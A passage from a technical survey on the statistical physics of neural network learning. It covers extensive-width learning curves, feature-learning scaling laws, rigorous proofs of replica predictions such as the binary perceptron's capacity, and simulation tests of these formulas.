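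where R is the overlap on the inputs that both networks receive. Even with R = 1, a student with half the teacher's hidden units has an error of 25%.

Missing inputs raise the student's lowest possible error more than missing hidden units do. If the student lacks 1% of the hidden units, its lowest possible error is 3.2%. If instead every hidden unit lacks 1% of its inputs, the lowest possible error is 11.4%, because the missing inputs slightly change each hidden unit's field, which reverses the sign of every unit whose field is near zero.

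## Learning curves when the hidden layer is as wide as the input

The calculations for committee machines assume a hidden layer much smaller than the input. In practical networks the two are often similar in size, but until 2025 there was no general way to treat this case with the replica method. In this case, the input dimension d and the number of hidden units k both go to infinity at a fixed ratio k/d.

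### Why the table of overlaps stops helping

The calculations for fully connected committees replace the weights with a k × k table of overlaps, whose size stays fixed as d grows. If k grows in proportion to d, the table grows as fast as the number of weights. With 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, a student has 20,000 weights and its table has 10,000 entries, so the replacement only halves the number of variables. The calculations for committees with many hidden units avoid this problem by taking d to infinity before k grows.

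The network has kd weights, a number proportional to d², so the number of examples P must also grow as d² to keep the load α = P/(kd) fixed. Papers on this regime usually report P/d² instead of α. When k = d/2, α = 2P/d².

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, derived learning curves for this regime. Their teacher has the output

y = (1/√k) Σ_i v_i σ(h_i) + noise, with h_i = w_i·x/√d,

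where σ is the activation, w_i is the weight vector of hidden unit i, v_i is its output weight (or readout), and the noise has variance Δ. The student knows the architecture, the noise level and the distribution of the weights, and it predicts the average output over all teachers consistent with the data. The error ε is the mean squared difference between this prediction and the teacher's noiseless output.

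Knowing the readouts as well would not help the student in the limit of large d, because there are only k of them, and the difficulty comes from the kd hidden weights.

### Expanding the activation

Barbier and colleagues write the activation as a sum of Hermite polynomials,

σ(h) = μ₁h + (μ₂/2)(h² − 1) + (μ₃/6)(h³ − 3h) + …,

after subtracting its mean. For Gaussian inputs the terms are uncorrelated, so each accounts for its own share of the variance of a hidden unit's output. This refines the earlier split into a linear part and a remainder.

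Summing each term over the hidden units shows what the examples can reveal about the teacher:

| Component | What it depends on | Unknowns for d = 200 | Learnable without knowing the individual units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The vector Σ v_i w_i | 200 | Completely |
| Quadratic | The matrix S = Σ v_i w_i w_iᵀ/√k | 20,100 | Partly |
| Cubic | A three-index array | About 1.35 million | No |

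When P is of order d², the student has far more examples than it needs to learn the linear component, and about as many as there are unknowns in the quadratic one. The cubic and higher components have too many unknowns to learn entry by entry. A student that has learned the individual vectors w_i can calculate these components, but for any other student they act as extra noise.

How much this matters depends on the activation. For ReLU, the linear component accounts for 73% of the variance, the quadratic component for 23% and the rest for 3%. For tanh(2h), which is odd and so has no quadratic component, the linear component accounts for 84% and the higher components for 16%.

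### The modified replica ansatz

The derivation assumes that the outputs of the teacher and several students on the same new input are jointly Gaussian. The only quantity needed is then the covariance C between two of these outputs. In Bayes-optimal learning, the teacher is statistically equivalent to a student, so C is the same for every pair, and the error is the variance of the teacher's output minus C.

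A covariance still depends on the whole k × k table. The Hermite expansion simplifies it, because the component of order ℓ involves only the ℓ-th powers of the overlaps. Barbier and colleagues assume that each student unit can align with at most one teacher unit. The k matched overlaps can then be large, while the roughly k² unmatched ones are of order 1/√d. The squares of the unmatched overlaps add up to a total comparable to that of the matched ones, so the quadratic component needs separate treatment. Their cubes and higher powers are negligible. This leaves

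C = μ₁² + ½μ₂²R₂ + ⟨v² g(q_v)⟩, with g(x) = Σ_{ℓ≥3} μ_ℓ² x^ℓ/ℓ!.

Here R₂ measures how well the student's matrix S matches the teacher's, q_v is the overlap of matched units whose readout has size v, and the brackets denote an average over the readouts. The first term contains no unknown because the student has already learned the linear component.

The hard step is computing the entropy, which requires counting the weight settings with a given R₂ and q_v. Fixing R₂ constrains products of four weights, which the usual methods cannot handle. Barbier and colleagues therefore treat the matrix S itself as the unknown. They replace its true distribution with a simpler one that has the correct second moment and keeps the correlations typical of a matrix built from products of weights. This leaves an average over all rotations of one large matrix relative to another, known as the Harish-Chandra–Itzykson–Zuber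 integral. The same integral appears in recovering a matrix from a noisy copy, and random matrix theory gives the value needed here.

If the activation has no quadratic component, the matrix terms drop out. For Gaussian weights and equal readouts, the calculation then reduces to maximising

G(q) = ½[q + ln(1−q)] − ½α ln[Δ + g(1) − g(q)].

The first term is the entropy term for Gibbs learning in a perceptron. The difference g(1) − g(q) in the second term is the generalisation error. A larger overlap with the teacher therefore improves the fit but leaves fewer possible weight settings.

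The unproven steps in this calculation include the usual continuation in the number of replicas, the Gaussian assumption, the neglect of unmatched overlaps and the simplified distribution of S. Replica symmetry is a safer assumption because it holds very generally in Bayes-optimal learning. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that their formula for one hidden layer is exact when the quadratic component is absent, and they have a partial proof.

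They make no such claim when it is present. For a purely quadratic activation with Gaussian weights, a rigorous formula agrees with the solution in which q is zero at every load, but their equations seem to select a positive q when the hidden layer is narrower than the input. The free entropies of the two solutions differ by at most about 1%, so the disagreement could come from numerical error in evaluating the matrix integral.

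### The universal phase and the specialised phase

At low loads, q is zero for every hidden unit. The student learns the linear component and part of any quadratic component, but no individual hidden unit. Its error is the same whether the teacher's hidden weights are Gaussian or binary, provided they have mean zero and variance one. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase. For ReLU, the error falls slowly as the student learns more of S. For tanh(2h), it stays constant at about 0.10 because the student can learn nothing more until it finds the individual units.

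At higher loads the student's hidden units align with the teacher's, as in the specialisation transition of a committee machine. The error then depends on the distribution of the hidden weights. For tanh(2h) the transition is abrupt, for the same reason as in a fully connected committee with many hidden units. With Δ = 0.1, the formula for G(q) gives a transition at α ≈ 3.5, where the overlap jumps from zero to about 0.83 and the error falls from 0.10 to 0.056.

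A purely quadratic activation shows why the distribution of the weights matters. With equal readouts, the output depends only on the squared length of the vector of hidden fields h_i. Rotating this vector changes the weights of every hidden unit but not the output. Gaussian weights are equally probable before and after the rotation, so no amount of data can identify the individual units. If the weights are binary, a rotation generally produces values other than ±1, which the student can rule out.

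A binary weight can hold at most one bit, but the information per weight in the universal solution keeps growing with the load, so the universal phase must end if the weights are binary. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) used this argument in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, which presents an earlier version of the theory, and located the transition by comparing the free entropies of the two solutions.

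The transition loads below are for k = d/2. "Cubic" means the activation (h³ − 3h)/√6.

| Activation | Hidden weights | Readouts | Δ | P/d² at the transition | Examples per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(2h) | Gaussian | Equal | 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| tanh(2h) | Gaussian | Four values | 0.1 | 1.0, then about 5 | 2.0, then about 10 |
| ReLU | Gaussian | Equal | 0.1 | 5.54 | 11.1 |
| Cubic | Gaussian | Equal | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
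| Cubic | Binary | Equal | 1.25 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Quadratic | Gaussian | Equal | Any | None | None |

The ReLU value and the second transition for four readout values are published. The other loads come from solving the formula for G(q), with a separate overlap for each readout size or the entropy of binary weights where needed. The ReLU value is the least certain because the earlier version of the theory treated the entries of S as independent in the specialised phase. That version's predictions deviated slightly from simulations near the transition, and the later version replaced the assumption.

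A student with binary weights specialises earlier than one with Gaussian weights because it has fewer possibilities to exclude. The first transition also comes earlier when the readouts are unequal. In the four-value case, half of the hidden units have readouts of ±1.34 and half have ±0.45. The student first recovers the strong units, which gives most of the improvement, and needs about five times as many examples to recover the weak ones. With Gaussian readouts, the theory predicts an endless series of such transitions.

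The formula describes the best possible student. In Monte Carlo simulations started close to the teacher, the error follows the specialised solution, but practical algorithms often remain at the universal solution.

### Earlier steps and deeper networks

In 2023 Hugo Cui, Florent Krzakala and Lenka Zdeborová studied wide networks with P proportional to d, where the student can learn only the linear component. In 2024 Antoine Maillard and co-workers let P grow as d² but considered only a quadratic activation and Gaussian weights, so the student only had to recover S. Barbier and colleagues also studied deeper networks. With two hidden layers and a tanh activation, the layer nearest the input specialises first. When both layers are half as wide as the input and Δ = 0.2, the second layer follows at P/d² ≈ 2.8, or about 3.7 examples per weight. For three or more hidden layers, they solved only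 activations with neither a linear nor a quadratic component. For these, all layers specialise at the same load, and deeper teachers require more examples per layer.

### Features of unequal strength

The four-value example suggests what happens when every hidden unit has a different readout. Nguyen and Barbier (2026) worked this out in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* for activations without a quadratic component. They call each teacher unit's weight vector a feature and the unit's readout v_i the feature's strength. In their main case, the strengths fall as a power law, v_i ∝ i^(−β), and their squares sum to 1.

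Their derivation uses a version of the cavity method in place of replicas. It singles out one feature and subtracts the student's best prediction of what all the others contribute. The remaining uncertainty about the others acts as additional noise, whose variance is the generalisation error ε itself. Learning feature i is then a problem with a single hidden unit and the signal-to-noise ratio

λ_i = (P/d) v_i²/(Δ + ε).

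The overlap q_i with the teacher's feature is the value of q that maximises

λ_i g(q) + q + ln(1−q).

ε in turn depends on all the overlaps, so the equations have to be solved together. When all the strengths are equal, the equations have the same stationary points as G(q).

The maximum is at q = 0 until λ_i reaches a threshold. For tanh(2h), the threshold is about 19.3, where the overlap jumps to about 0.75. The student learns the features in order of strength because stronger features have higher signal-to-noise ratios. Each feature learned brings a jump in its overlap and a small drop in error. Nguyen and Barbier call the number of features above the threshold the effective width, k_c. A student with this amount of data can't distinguish the remaining features from noise, and a teacher with only k_c hidden units and a higher noise level would be equally hard to learn.

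The jumps depend on the activation having no quadratic component. With a single hidden unit, ReLU has no transition, and the absolute value |h| has a continuous one.

### Scaling laws

A power-law hierarchy of features leads to a power law for the error. An unlearned feature contributes an error proportional to v_i². Well above the threshold, a learned feature contributes about (Δ + ε)d/P, whatever its strength, because the student learns a stronger feature proportionally more precisely. The total error is therefore of order

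k_c d/P + Σ_{i>k_c} v_i².

For β above ½, most of the total strength is in the first few features. Feature i crosses the threshold when P/d is of order i^(2β), so k_c grows as (P/d)^(1/(2β)). Both terms of the error then have the same order, and

ε ∝ P^(1/(2β) − 1).

With β = 1, for instance, quadrupling the number of examples doubles the number of learned features and halves the error. The error decays more slowly than 1/P because each newly learned feature adds d weights for the student to estimate.

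Once P is well above k^(2β)d, the student has learned all k features, and further examples only refine them. The error then falls as kd/P, the usual law for a fixed number of parameters. Nguyen and Barbier describe both regimes with one relation, ε of order k_c d/P, where only the growth of k_c differs between regimes.

If k grows as d and P as d², the same argument shows how the number of learnable features depends on the distribution of strengths:

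| Feature strengths | Number of learnable features | Optimal error |
|---|---|---|
| All comparable, or a power law with β < ½ | Order d | Order 1 |
| Power law with β > ½ | Order d^(1/(2β)) | Order d^(1/(2β) − 1) |
| Exponentially decreasing | Order ln d | Order (ln d)/d |
| Only a fixed number nonzero | Order 1 | Order 1/d |

For a teacher with 10,000 inputs and β = 1, only on the order of a hundred features can be learned from this amount of data.

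The cavity derivation is also heuristic. It assumes that the uncertainty about the other features acts as independent Gaussian noise, that each overlap settles at a definite value, and that different features barely overlap. Nguyen and Barbier proved the last of these only for equal strengths. Their Monte Carlo runs agree with the predicted overlaps and errors, but the runs started with the first k_c features set to the teacher's values, so they don't test the prediction of k_c.

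The exponents have some independent support. Leonardo Defilippis and colleagues had obtained the same dependence on the amount of data for teachers with few hidden units and activations that include a quadratic component. Nguyen and Barbier take this as a sign that the exponents do not depend on the width or the type of activation.

For two hidden layers, of widths k₁ and k₂, they adapted the earlier replica formula to unequal readouts. The student learns only the linear component until P is of order k₁d, when it learns the first layer and the strongest second-layer features in a single jump. For larger P, the error falls as k₁d/P for every distribution of readouts, instead of following the slower power law of the one-layer network. The readouts still determine how many second-layer features the student can learn, but change the error only by a constant factor.

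## Mathematical proofs of replica predictions

Mathematicians have proved several replica results without justifying the replica method. None of their proofs continues the number of replicas from whole numbers to zero. They use other methods, most of which depend on a special property of the problem, such as a convex set of solutions or a teacher of the same type as the student.

### Continuous weights and convexity

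Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved Gardner's volume formula for every non-negative margin. Michel Talagrand also proved the formula. The cavity derivation assumes that the weights are only weakly correlated across the solutions, which can be proved using convexity. If parallel hyperplanes cut a convex set into slices, the size of the slices rises to a single peak and then falls, so the solutions cannot form two separate clusters along any direction.

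Stojnic found a shorter proof of the capacity alone. Give the weight vector w length 1, and multiply each input by its label, so that w fits example μ if w·x_μ ≥ κ. For each w, let λ be a list of P non-negative numbers of total length 1, chosen to put as much emphasis as possible on the examples that w fails to fit. No solution exists exactly when

ξ = min_w max_λ Σ_μ λ_μ(κ − w·x_μ)

is positive. This expression contains NP random numbers. A comparison theorem that Yehoram Gordon proved in the 1980s gives a lower bound on ξ by replacing them with two independent random vectors, h with N entries and g with P entries. The minimum over w then contributes −|h|, which is close to −√N. The maximum over λ contributes the length of the positive part of g + κ, which is close to √(P I(κ)), where I(κ) is again the integral in Gardner's formula. For large N the bound becomes

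ξ/√N ≥ √(α I(κ)) − 1.

The right-hand side is positive when α exceeds 1/I(κ), so the capacity cannot be larger than Gardner's value.

To show that solutions exist below this load, Stojnic exchanges the minimum and the maximum and applies the comparison again. The exchange requires w to range over a convex set. When the margin is non-negative, the solid ball, which is convex, can replace the sphere, and the two bounds both equal Gardner's capacity.

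At a negative margin, only the first half of the argument works. Gardner's values of 4.77 at κ = −0.5 and 13.3 at κ = −1 are therefore proven upper bounds, which settles a conjecture of Talagrand's. These bounds are consistent with the replica prediction that symmetry breaking lowers the capacity, but they don't determine by how much. Stojnic also extended the argument to biased patterns and confirmed Gardner's result for them.

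### Why averages fail for binary weights

Mathematicians call the perceptron with binary weights the Ising perceptron. Its solutions are isolated points, so proofs cannot rely on convexity. Computing the expected number of solutions shows that the capacity is at most 1. Jeong Han Kim and James Roche in 1998, and Talagrand in 1999, proved that the capacity lies strictly between 0 and 1, but did not determine its value. In 2024 Dylan Altschuler and Konstantin Tikhomirov lowered the upper bound to 0.847.

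The usual way to locate such a threshold uses the first two moments of the number of solutions Z. If the average of Z tends to zero, there are almost never any solutions. In the other direction,

P(Z > 0) ≥ ⟨Z⟩²/⟨Z²⟩,

so solutions exist with positive probability as long as the ratio on the right does not vanish.

This method works for the symmetric binary perceptron, which requires every stability to lie between −κ and κ. If w is a solution, so is −w, which puts the centre of mass of the solutions at the origin. In the ordinary binary perceptron, the solutions share a common direction, and their centre of mass varies with the training set. Near capacity, its squared distance from the origin is 0.56 if each solution has length 1. Rare training sets with an unusual centre of mass dominate both ⟨Z⟩ and ⟨Z²⟩. Huang (2024) explains in *Capacity Threshold for the Ising Perceptron* that Z is then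 typically exponentially smaller than its average, and ⟨Z⟩² is exponentially smaller than ⟨Z²⟩.

### The lower bound

Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity Lower Bound for the Ising Perceptron*, avoided these fluctuations by fixing the centre of mass before taking averages. They located it with approximate message passing, an algorithm that repeatedly applies the TAP equations. Each step uses the current estimate m of the average weights to estimate each example's stability, then sums contributions from the examples to get a new m. Examples with low stability contribute more. Each step also subtracts a correction so that an estimate does not feed back on itself.

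These iterates are useful because their statistics in a large network follow a simple recursion after any fixed number of steps, as Erwin Bolthausen and, separately, Mohsen Bayati and Andrea Montanari had proved. They are also useful because fixing them imposes only linear conditions on the patterns, so the remaining randomness is still Gaussian.

Ding and Sun then counted only the solutions that have the expected inner products with the iterates. This count cannot exceed Z, so showing that it is positive proves that Z is positive too. Its conditional average grows as e^(Ns), where s is Krauth and Mézard's entropy, which is positive below a load of 0.833.

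The second moment counts pairs of solutions. A number λ describes how similar two solutions are once their common part along m is removed, with λ = 0 for unrelated solutions and λ = 1 for identical ones. A function S(λ) gives the exponential rate at which pairs with similarity λ contribute, relative to unrelated pairs. Ding and Sun assumed that S is negative everywhere except at 0 and 1. If it were positive anywhere else, pairs with that similarity would dominate the second moment and make the bound useless. They supported the assumption with non-rigorous numerical integration.

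Under this condition, solutions exist at every load below 0.833 with a probability that does not vanish as N grows. The second-moment ratio stays bounded but does not approach 1, so the argument alone cannot show that the probability approaches 1.

### Sharp thresholds

Xu (2019), in *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model*, supplied the missing step for ±1 patterns by proving that the probability of having no solution rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 over a range of loads whose relative width shrinks to zero.

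If the change were gradual, general theorems on threshold phenomena would imply that adding some small group of k patterns to the rest would almost certainly leave no solution. Reversing signs and reordering the weights turns almost any group of k patterns into almost any other, apart from small changes, so random groups would be nearly as effective. Adding a vanishing fraction of N further patterns would then be enough to eliminate every solution, so the change cannot be gradual.

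The theorem guarantees a relative width of (ln ln N)^(−1/10), which is still 84% at N = 10¹⁰⁰, so it describes only the limit N → ∞. It also does not give the threshold's location or rule out that the location drifts with N.

Shuta Nakajima and Nike Sun extended the result to Gaussian patterns and many other distributions, and showed that the threshold is the same for all of them. If the probability that some choice of weights fits all the patterns stays above a positive constant at one load, it must then approach 1 at any lower load. Ding and Sun's conclusion therefore holds for almost every training set.

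### The upper bound

A proof that no solution exists above 0.833 must account for every solution, not just a convenient subset. Huang therefore used a planted model, which reverses the order in which the random quantities are drawn. The centre of mass m and the pushes from the examples are drawn first. The patterns are then drawn at random, on the condition that m and the pushes solve the TAP equations. These equations are linear in the patterns, so the patterns remain Gaussian and the expected number of solutions is easy to calculate.

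The hard part is showing that the planted model resembles the real one. Huang proved that an event with exponentially small probability in the planted model is also very unlikely in the real one. The proof requires the TAP equations to have essentially one solution in the relevant region. A set of patterns with T solutions could have come from T different planted models. Message passing recovers the planted solution in almost every draw, but on a given set of patterns it can find only one of the T solutions. Sets with more than one solution must therefore be rare.

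What remains is an optimisation over two variables. Let h be the field on a weight, so that its average in the planted centre is tanh(h). Huang sorts the 2^N weight vectors into groups in which weights with field h have the average

tanh(λ₁h + λ₂ tanh h).

At a load of 0.833, the function S(λ₁, λ₂) is an upper bound on the logarithm of the expected number of solutions in each group, divided by N. Huang's condition is that S is never positive. S is zero at (1, 0), which corresponds to the group centred on the planted m. If the condition holds, any increase in the load above 0.833 makes the expected number of solutions exponentially small.

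### The computer-assisted verification

In July 2026 Shmalo verified both conditions in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, and so proved Krauth and Mézard's prediction. As N grows, the capacity of the binary perceptron at zero margin converges to a constant between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. The theorem holds for Gaussian patterns, and Nakajima and Sun's result extends it to the ±1 patterns of the original calculation.

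The verification uses interval arithmetic, in which the computer replaces each number by an interval that certainly contains it. If the interval for a function's value over a whole cell lies below zero, the function is negative throughout that cell. Three features of the two functions prevented a direct check:

- Huang's variables range over an infinite plane, and in some directions the function approaches zero far from the origin. Shmalo replaced them with two averages that stay within a bounded convex region.
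- Both functions are exactly zero at their maximum, where an interval cannot settle the sign. For Huang's function, the proof shows that an upper bound on it is concave along every ray leaving the maximum, where its slope is zero. It therefore cannot rise above zero nearby. For Ding and Sun's function, the proof uses the signs of its first and second derivatives.
- In places the functions are only about 0.001 below zero, so each interval has to be very narrow.

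The check also showed that some constants in an early version of Ding and Sun's paper were slightly wrong near λ = 1, and Shmalo's proof contains a corrected estimate.

Two AI systems did most of this work. Anthropic's Fable 5 devised the main mathematical steps and wrote most of the code and the first manuscript. OpenAI's Codex audited the proof, repaired parts of the verification and completed the final runs. Shmalo set the goal, supervised the runs and reviewed the mathematics. Interval arithmetic guarantees the calculations but not the formulas behind them. Cross-checks caught two errors before the final runs, including a wrong sign in a second derivative.

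The theorem covers only zero margin. Huang's upper bound extends to other margins, but only under numerical conditions that depend on κ. Nakajima (2025), in *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron*, proved for every non-negative margin that the replica-symmetric equations have exactly one solution below the binary capacity given by Gardner's criterion and none at or above it. Ding and Sun had needed a numerical check for this step at zero margin. Nakajima's proof is fully analytic, and GPT-5 helped develop some of its intermediate steps.

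The capacity theorem also does not give the number of solutions at lower loads. Talagrand proved the replica-symmetric entropy formula at small loads, and Bolthausen, Nakajima, Sun and Xu later extended his result to more general conditions on the examples.

### Upper bounds for tree committees

The first half of Stojnic's comparison argument does not need convexity, so it also applies to networks with a hidden layer. Stojnic (2023) used it in *Capacity of the treelike sign perceptrons neural networks with one hidden layer* to prove that the replica-symmetric capacity of a tree committee is an upper bound on its true capacity for any odd number of hidden units K.

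For large K, Mitchison and Durbin's logarithmic bound is lower. *Lifted RDT based capacity analysis of the 1-hidden layer treelike sign perceptrons* (Stojnic, 2023) adds a parameter to the comparison and obtains a sharper bound, which improves on Mitchison and Durbin's for every K.

| Hidden units K | Mitchison–Durbin bound | Replica-symmetric value, now a proven bound | Sharper comparison bound |
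|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.42 | 4.02 | 3.43 |
| 5 | 6.43 | 5.77 | 4.03 |
| 7 | 7.05 | 7.31 | 4.39 |

For K = 3, the sharper bound rules out the replica-symmetric value of 4.02 but is consistent with the value of 3.14 from one-step symmetry breaking. It does not prove that a committee can store 3.14 examples per weight.

For linear hidden units, the capacity is known exactly. According to *Fixed width treelike neural networks capacity analysis* (2024), it equals that of a single perceptron for any hidden-layer width.

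### The interpolation method for learning curves

Most proofs of learning curves use a method that Francesco Guerra and Fabio Toninelli introduced for spin glasses in 2002. The method connects the original problem to a much simpler one by a continuous path and tracks how the average log volume changes along it.

For a perceptron, let t run from 0 to 1 and replace the field w·x/√N that determines each label by

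√(1−t) w·x/√N + √(qt) V + √((1−q)t) W.

V and W are independent Gaussian numbers, drawn separately for each example. The student is given V but not W. It also receives a noisy copy of each of the teacher's weights, with a signal strength rt that grows along the path.

At t = 0 this is the original problem. At t = 1 the inputs have dropped out, leaving a separate one-variable problem for each weight and each label. These problems contribute the functions ψ(r) and αΨ(q) in the replica formula for committee machines. The change in the log volume along the path gives the formula's other term, −½rq, plus a remainder. The remainder is the average of (Q − q)(A − r), where Q is the overlap between student and teacher and A measures how much the examples reveal about the weights.

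The replica formula is exact if the remainder vanishes, which happens if Q is practically the same for every typical student and q equals that value. Jean Barbier and Nicolas Macris therefore let q and r vary along the path, so that q can follow the true average of Q.

### Why a matched teacher prevents symmetry breaking

In Bayes-optimal learning, the equivalence between the teacher and a random student also prevents the overlap from taking several values.

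Suppose the student also receives a noisy copy of the teacher's weights, with a very weak signal of strength s. The average overlap with the teacher rises with s because the student has more information. If the overlaps were widely spread, a tiny increase in s would favour the students closest to the teacher, and the average overlap would rise at a rate proportional to N. It cannot rise that fast over any appreciable range of s, because it cannot exceed 1. The overlap therefore concentrates on a single value for almost every s. Letting s go to zero as N grows leaves the log volume per weight unchanged. The weak signal also selects one of several equivalent solutions, such as committees that differ only in the order of their hidden units.

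Without a matched teacher, the overlap between two students can behave differently from the overlap between student and teacher. For example, the student–teacher overlap may have a single value while the students form separate clusters.

### Which learning curves are theorems

In 2019 Barbier, Krzakala, Macris, Miolane and Zdeborová used adaptive interpolation to prove the replica formula for generalised linear models, in which the label is a fixed and possibly noisy function of one weighted sum of the inputs. The theorem gives the Bayes-optimal error at almost every load, for weights drawn independently from a known distribution.

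The theorem covers the perceptron's Bayes-optimal and Gibbs curves and the binary perceptron's jump to zero error. It also applies to labels with random errors if the student knows the error rate. Because the theorem describes only the equilibrium, it does not determine how long the poor metastable state lasts beyond the jump.

*The committee machine*, by Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, extends the proof to the overlap matrix of a network with a fixed number of hidden units, under a technical assumption. The result that a committee with two hidden units specialises at 1.02 examples per weight relies on the resulting formula. The jump at 7.65 for many hidden units also requires taking the number of hidden units to infinity, which the theorem does not cover.

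A convex training loss again makes proofs possible, even when the student is not Bayes-optimal. In *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues proved the replica formula for students that minimise a convex loss plus a penalty on large weights. Their result covers the learning curves for ridge and logistic regression.

### Bounds that apply to every student

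Haussler and colleagues used a simpler approach that gives upper bounds on the error instead of exact curves. They group the possible students into shells by generalisation error. A student with error ε fits m independent examples with probability (1−ε)^m. They multiply this probability by the number of students in each shell, then add up the results for all shells with error above some value. The sum is an upper bound on the probability that any student in those shells fits all m examples.

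For a large binary perceptron, the number of students with error ε is about e^(Ns(ε)), where s is the same entropy as in the high-temperature limit, written in terms of the error. At load α, students with error ε almost certainly disappear if

s(ε) < −α ln(1−ε).

At a load of α = 1, this rules out errors above 50%. The upper limit on the error falls to about 26% as α approaches 1.448, the threshold that Lyuu and Rivin found from the same kind of average, and then drops to zero. The replica calculation predicts that the error drops to zero from almost the same value, but at α = 1.245.

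The same inequality also rules out wrong students close to the teacher, which proves that the teacher is isolated. At a load of 1.3, any wrong student that fits the data must have an error between about 15% and 38%.

The bound holds for every student that fits the data, whereas the Gibbs curve describes a typical one. It is much stronger than bounds based only on the total number of students or the VC dimension, which guarantee perfect learning only after about N^(3/2) examples. With N = 1,000, that is roughly 32,000 examples instead of 1,448. But the method works only for a finite number of students, because the sum over students diverges when the weights are continuous.

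### Predictions without proofs

Almost every capacity that depends on replica symmetry breaking lacks a proof. The unproved results include the capacity of the perceptron at a negative margin, the value of 3.14 for a committee with three hidden units, the √(ln K) growth for larger committees, and the values for ReLU and other smooth activations. The minimum number of errors above a perceptron's capacity is also unproved. The binary perceptron is an exception because replica symmetry holds up to its capacity.

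Replica predictions that involve symmetry breaking can sometimes be proved. In 2006 Talagrand published a proof of Parisi's formula for Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's spin glass. In that model, the remainder in the interpolation has a fixed sign even when the overlap takes many values, so the method gives a bound in one direction. But the perceptron's remainder is a product of two different deviations and generally has no fixed sign.

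The least secure learning-curve predictions are those for students that are neither Bayes-optimal nor trained on a convex loss. Examples are Sporre's binary student with missing inputs, a binary student with a Gaussian teacher, and the memorising networks of Pérez Ortiz and colleagues. When the hidden layer is as wide as the input, even the Bayes-optimal theory has only a partial proof.

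## Simulations that sample or enumerate solutions

Replica formulas describe infinitely large networks whose weights are drawn at random from the version space. Simulations can test these formulas by enumerating every solution of a small network or sampling at random from the solutions of a larger one. If the results approach the formula as the networks grow, the calculation is probably right for its model, including its unproven steps. The agreement doesn't show that the formula describes trained networks, because a training algorithm may tend to find unusual solutions. In the binary perceptron, for example, search algorithms find solutions in rare dense clusters that a random draw would almost never reach.

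### The largest margin

Gardner's formula α_c(κ) also gives the largest margin a perceptron can reach at a given load. Krauth and Mézard (1987), in *Learning algorithms with optimal stability in neural networks*, devised an algorithm to measure it. The algorithm starts with all weights at zero and finds the example with the lowest value of y w·x. If that value is below a threshold c, it updates the weights by adding the example's input times its label, divided by N, and repeats. It stops once every example reaches c. The margin is then the lowest value divided by the length of the weight vector.

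A higher threshold c gives a better margin, because each correction is small compared with the weights. Krauth and Mézard proved that, for each training set, the best possible margin lies between the margin found and that margin multiplied by |w|²N/(cM), where M is the number of corrections. This factor never exceeds 2 + 1/c and approaches 1 as c grows.

They used c = 10 and about 100 random training sets for each network size, and extrapolated both bounds to infinite N. The results agreed with Gardner's curve at every load they tried. At half an example per weight, where the formula gives a margin of 1.03, they plotted results for networks of 20 to 80 weights. Their error bars included the gap between the two bounds, sampling noise and "a subjective estimate" of the uncertainty in the extrapolation.

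This test is unusually clean because the problem is convex, so the algorithm cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. It supported the formula at positive margins long before Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved it.

### Enumerating binary weights

No comparable algorithm exists for binary weights, but a small network has few enough weight vectors to try them all. With 30 weights there are about a billion. Each additional weight doubles the work, so searching 60 weights would take about a billion times as long as searching 30. If an exhaustive search finds no solution, none exists, whereas a learning algorithm can fail even when a solution exists.

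The choice of inputs matters at these sizes. With 30 weights and ±1 inputs, the weighted sum is exactly zero for 14% of weight vectors, which leaves the output undefined. An odd number of weights avoids these ties, but the stabilities still come in steps of about 0.37. Gaussian inputs have neither problem, and the hyperplanes they define have no special alignment with the hypercube of weight vectors. Krauth and Mézard (1989) noted that the capacity is the same for both kinds of input when N is infinite, so a simulation can use whichever converges faster. Nakajima and Sun later proved this equivalence.

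The first estimates of the binary perceptron's capacity were rough. Amaldi and Nicolis put it between 0.6 and 0.9, and Gardner and Derrida's simulations of small networks gave 0.75 ± 0.05, which Krauth and Mézard called marginally compatible with their prediction of 0.83. Krauth and Opper used Gaussian inputs and got about 0.82. They also measured the largest attainable margin over a wide range of loads. At a load of 10 they found −1.52 ± 0.02, and the prediction was −1.508, so the vanishing-entropy condition also works far from zero margin.

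### Extrapolating to infinite networks

In a small network the share of training sets that the network can fit falls gradually as the load rises. Nadler and Fink (1996), in *Finite size scaling in neural networks*, estimated the capacity from the way this fall steepens with N. Finite-size scaling assumes that near the capacity the share depends on the load and the network size only through the combination

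y = (α − α_c) N^(1/ν).

The exponent ν determines how quickly the fall steepens as network size increases. The curves for all network sizes cross at α_c, and rescaling them with the right α_c and ν merges them into a single curve f(y).

Schläfli's count provides a check because it gives the exact share for a perceptron with continuous weights. For this perceptron, α_c = 2, ν = 2 and f(y) = ½[1 − erf(y/2)]. For instance, a network with 100 weights at a load of 2.2 has the same y as one with 400 weights at a load of 2.1, and each can fit between 8% and 9% of random training sets.

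Nadler and Fink then enumerated binary networks with up to 30 weights, using Gaussian inputs and about 1,000 training sets per data point. Their two-layer networks were tree machines with K hidden units.

| Binary network | Predicted capacity | Capacity from enumeration | Share of training sets storable at capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0.833 | 0.796 ± 0.010 | 70% |
| Committee, K = 3 | 0.92 | 0.899 ± 0.008 | 49% |
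| Committee, K = 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 | 0.932 ± 0.012 | 36% |
| Parity, K = 2 | 1 | 0.992 ± 0.005 | 37% |
| Parity, K = 3 | 1 | 0.998 ± 0.005 | 22% |
| Parity, K = 4 | 1 | 0.999 ± 0.008 | 12% |
| Parity, K = 5 | 1 | 0.983 ± 0.009 | 7% |

The perceptron's value is almost four standard errors below the predicted 0.833. Nadler and Fink concluded that one-step replica symmetry breaking was not enough for the binary perceptron, provided that finite-size scaling holds. The prediction has since been proved, so the extrapolation must be wrong. They estimated their errors by resampling the data, which measures sampling noise but cannot show that 10 to 30 weights are too few for the scaling formula to hold.

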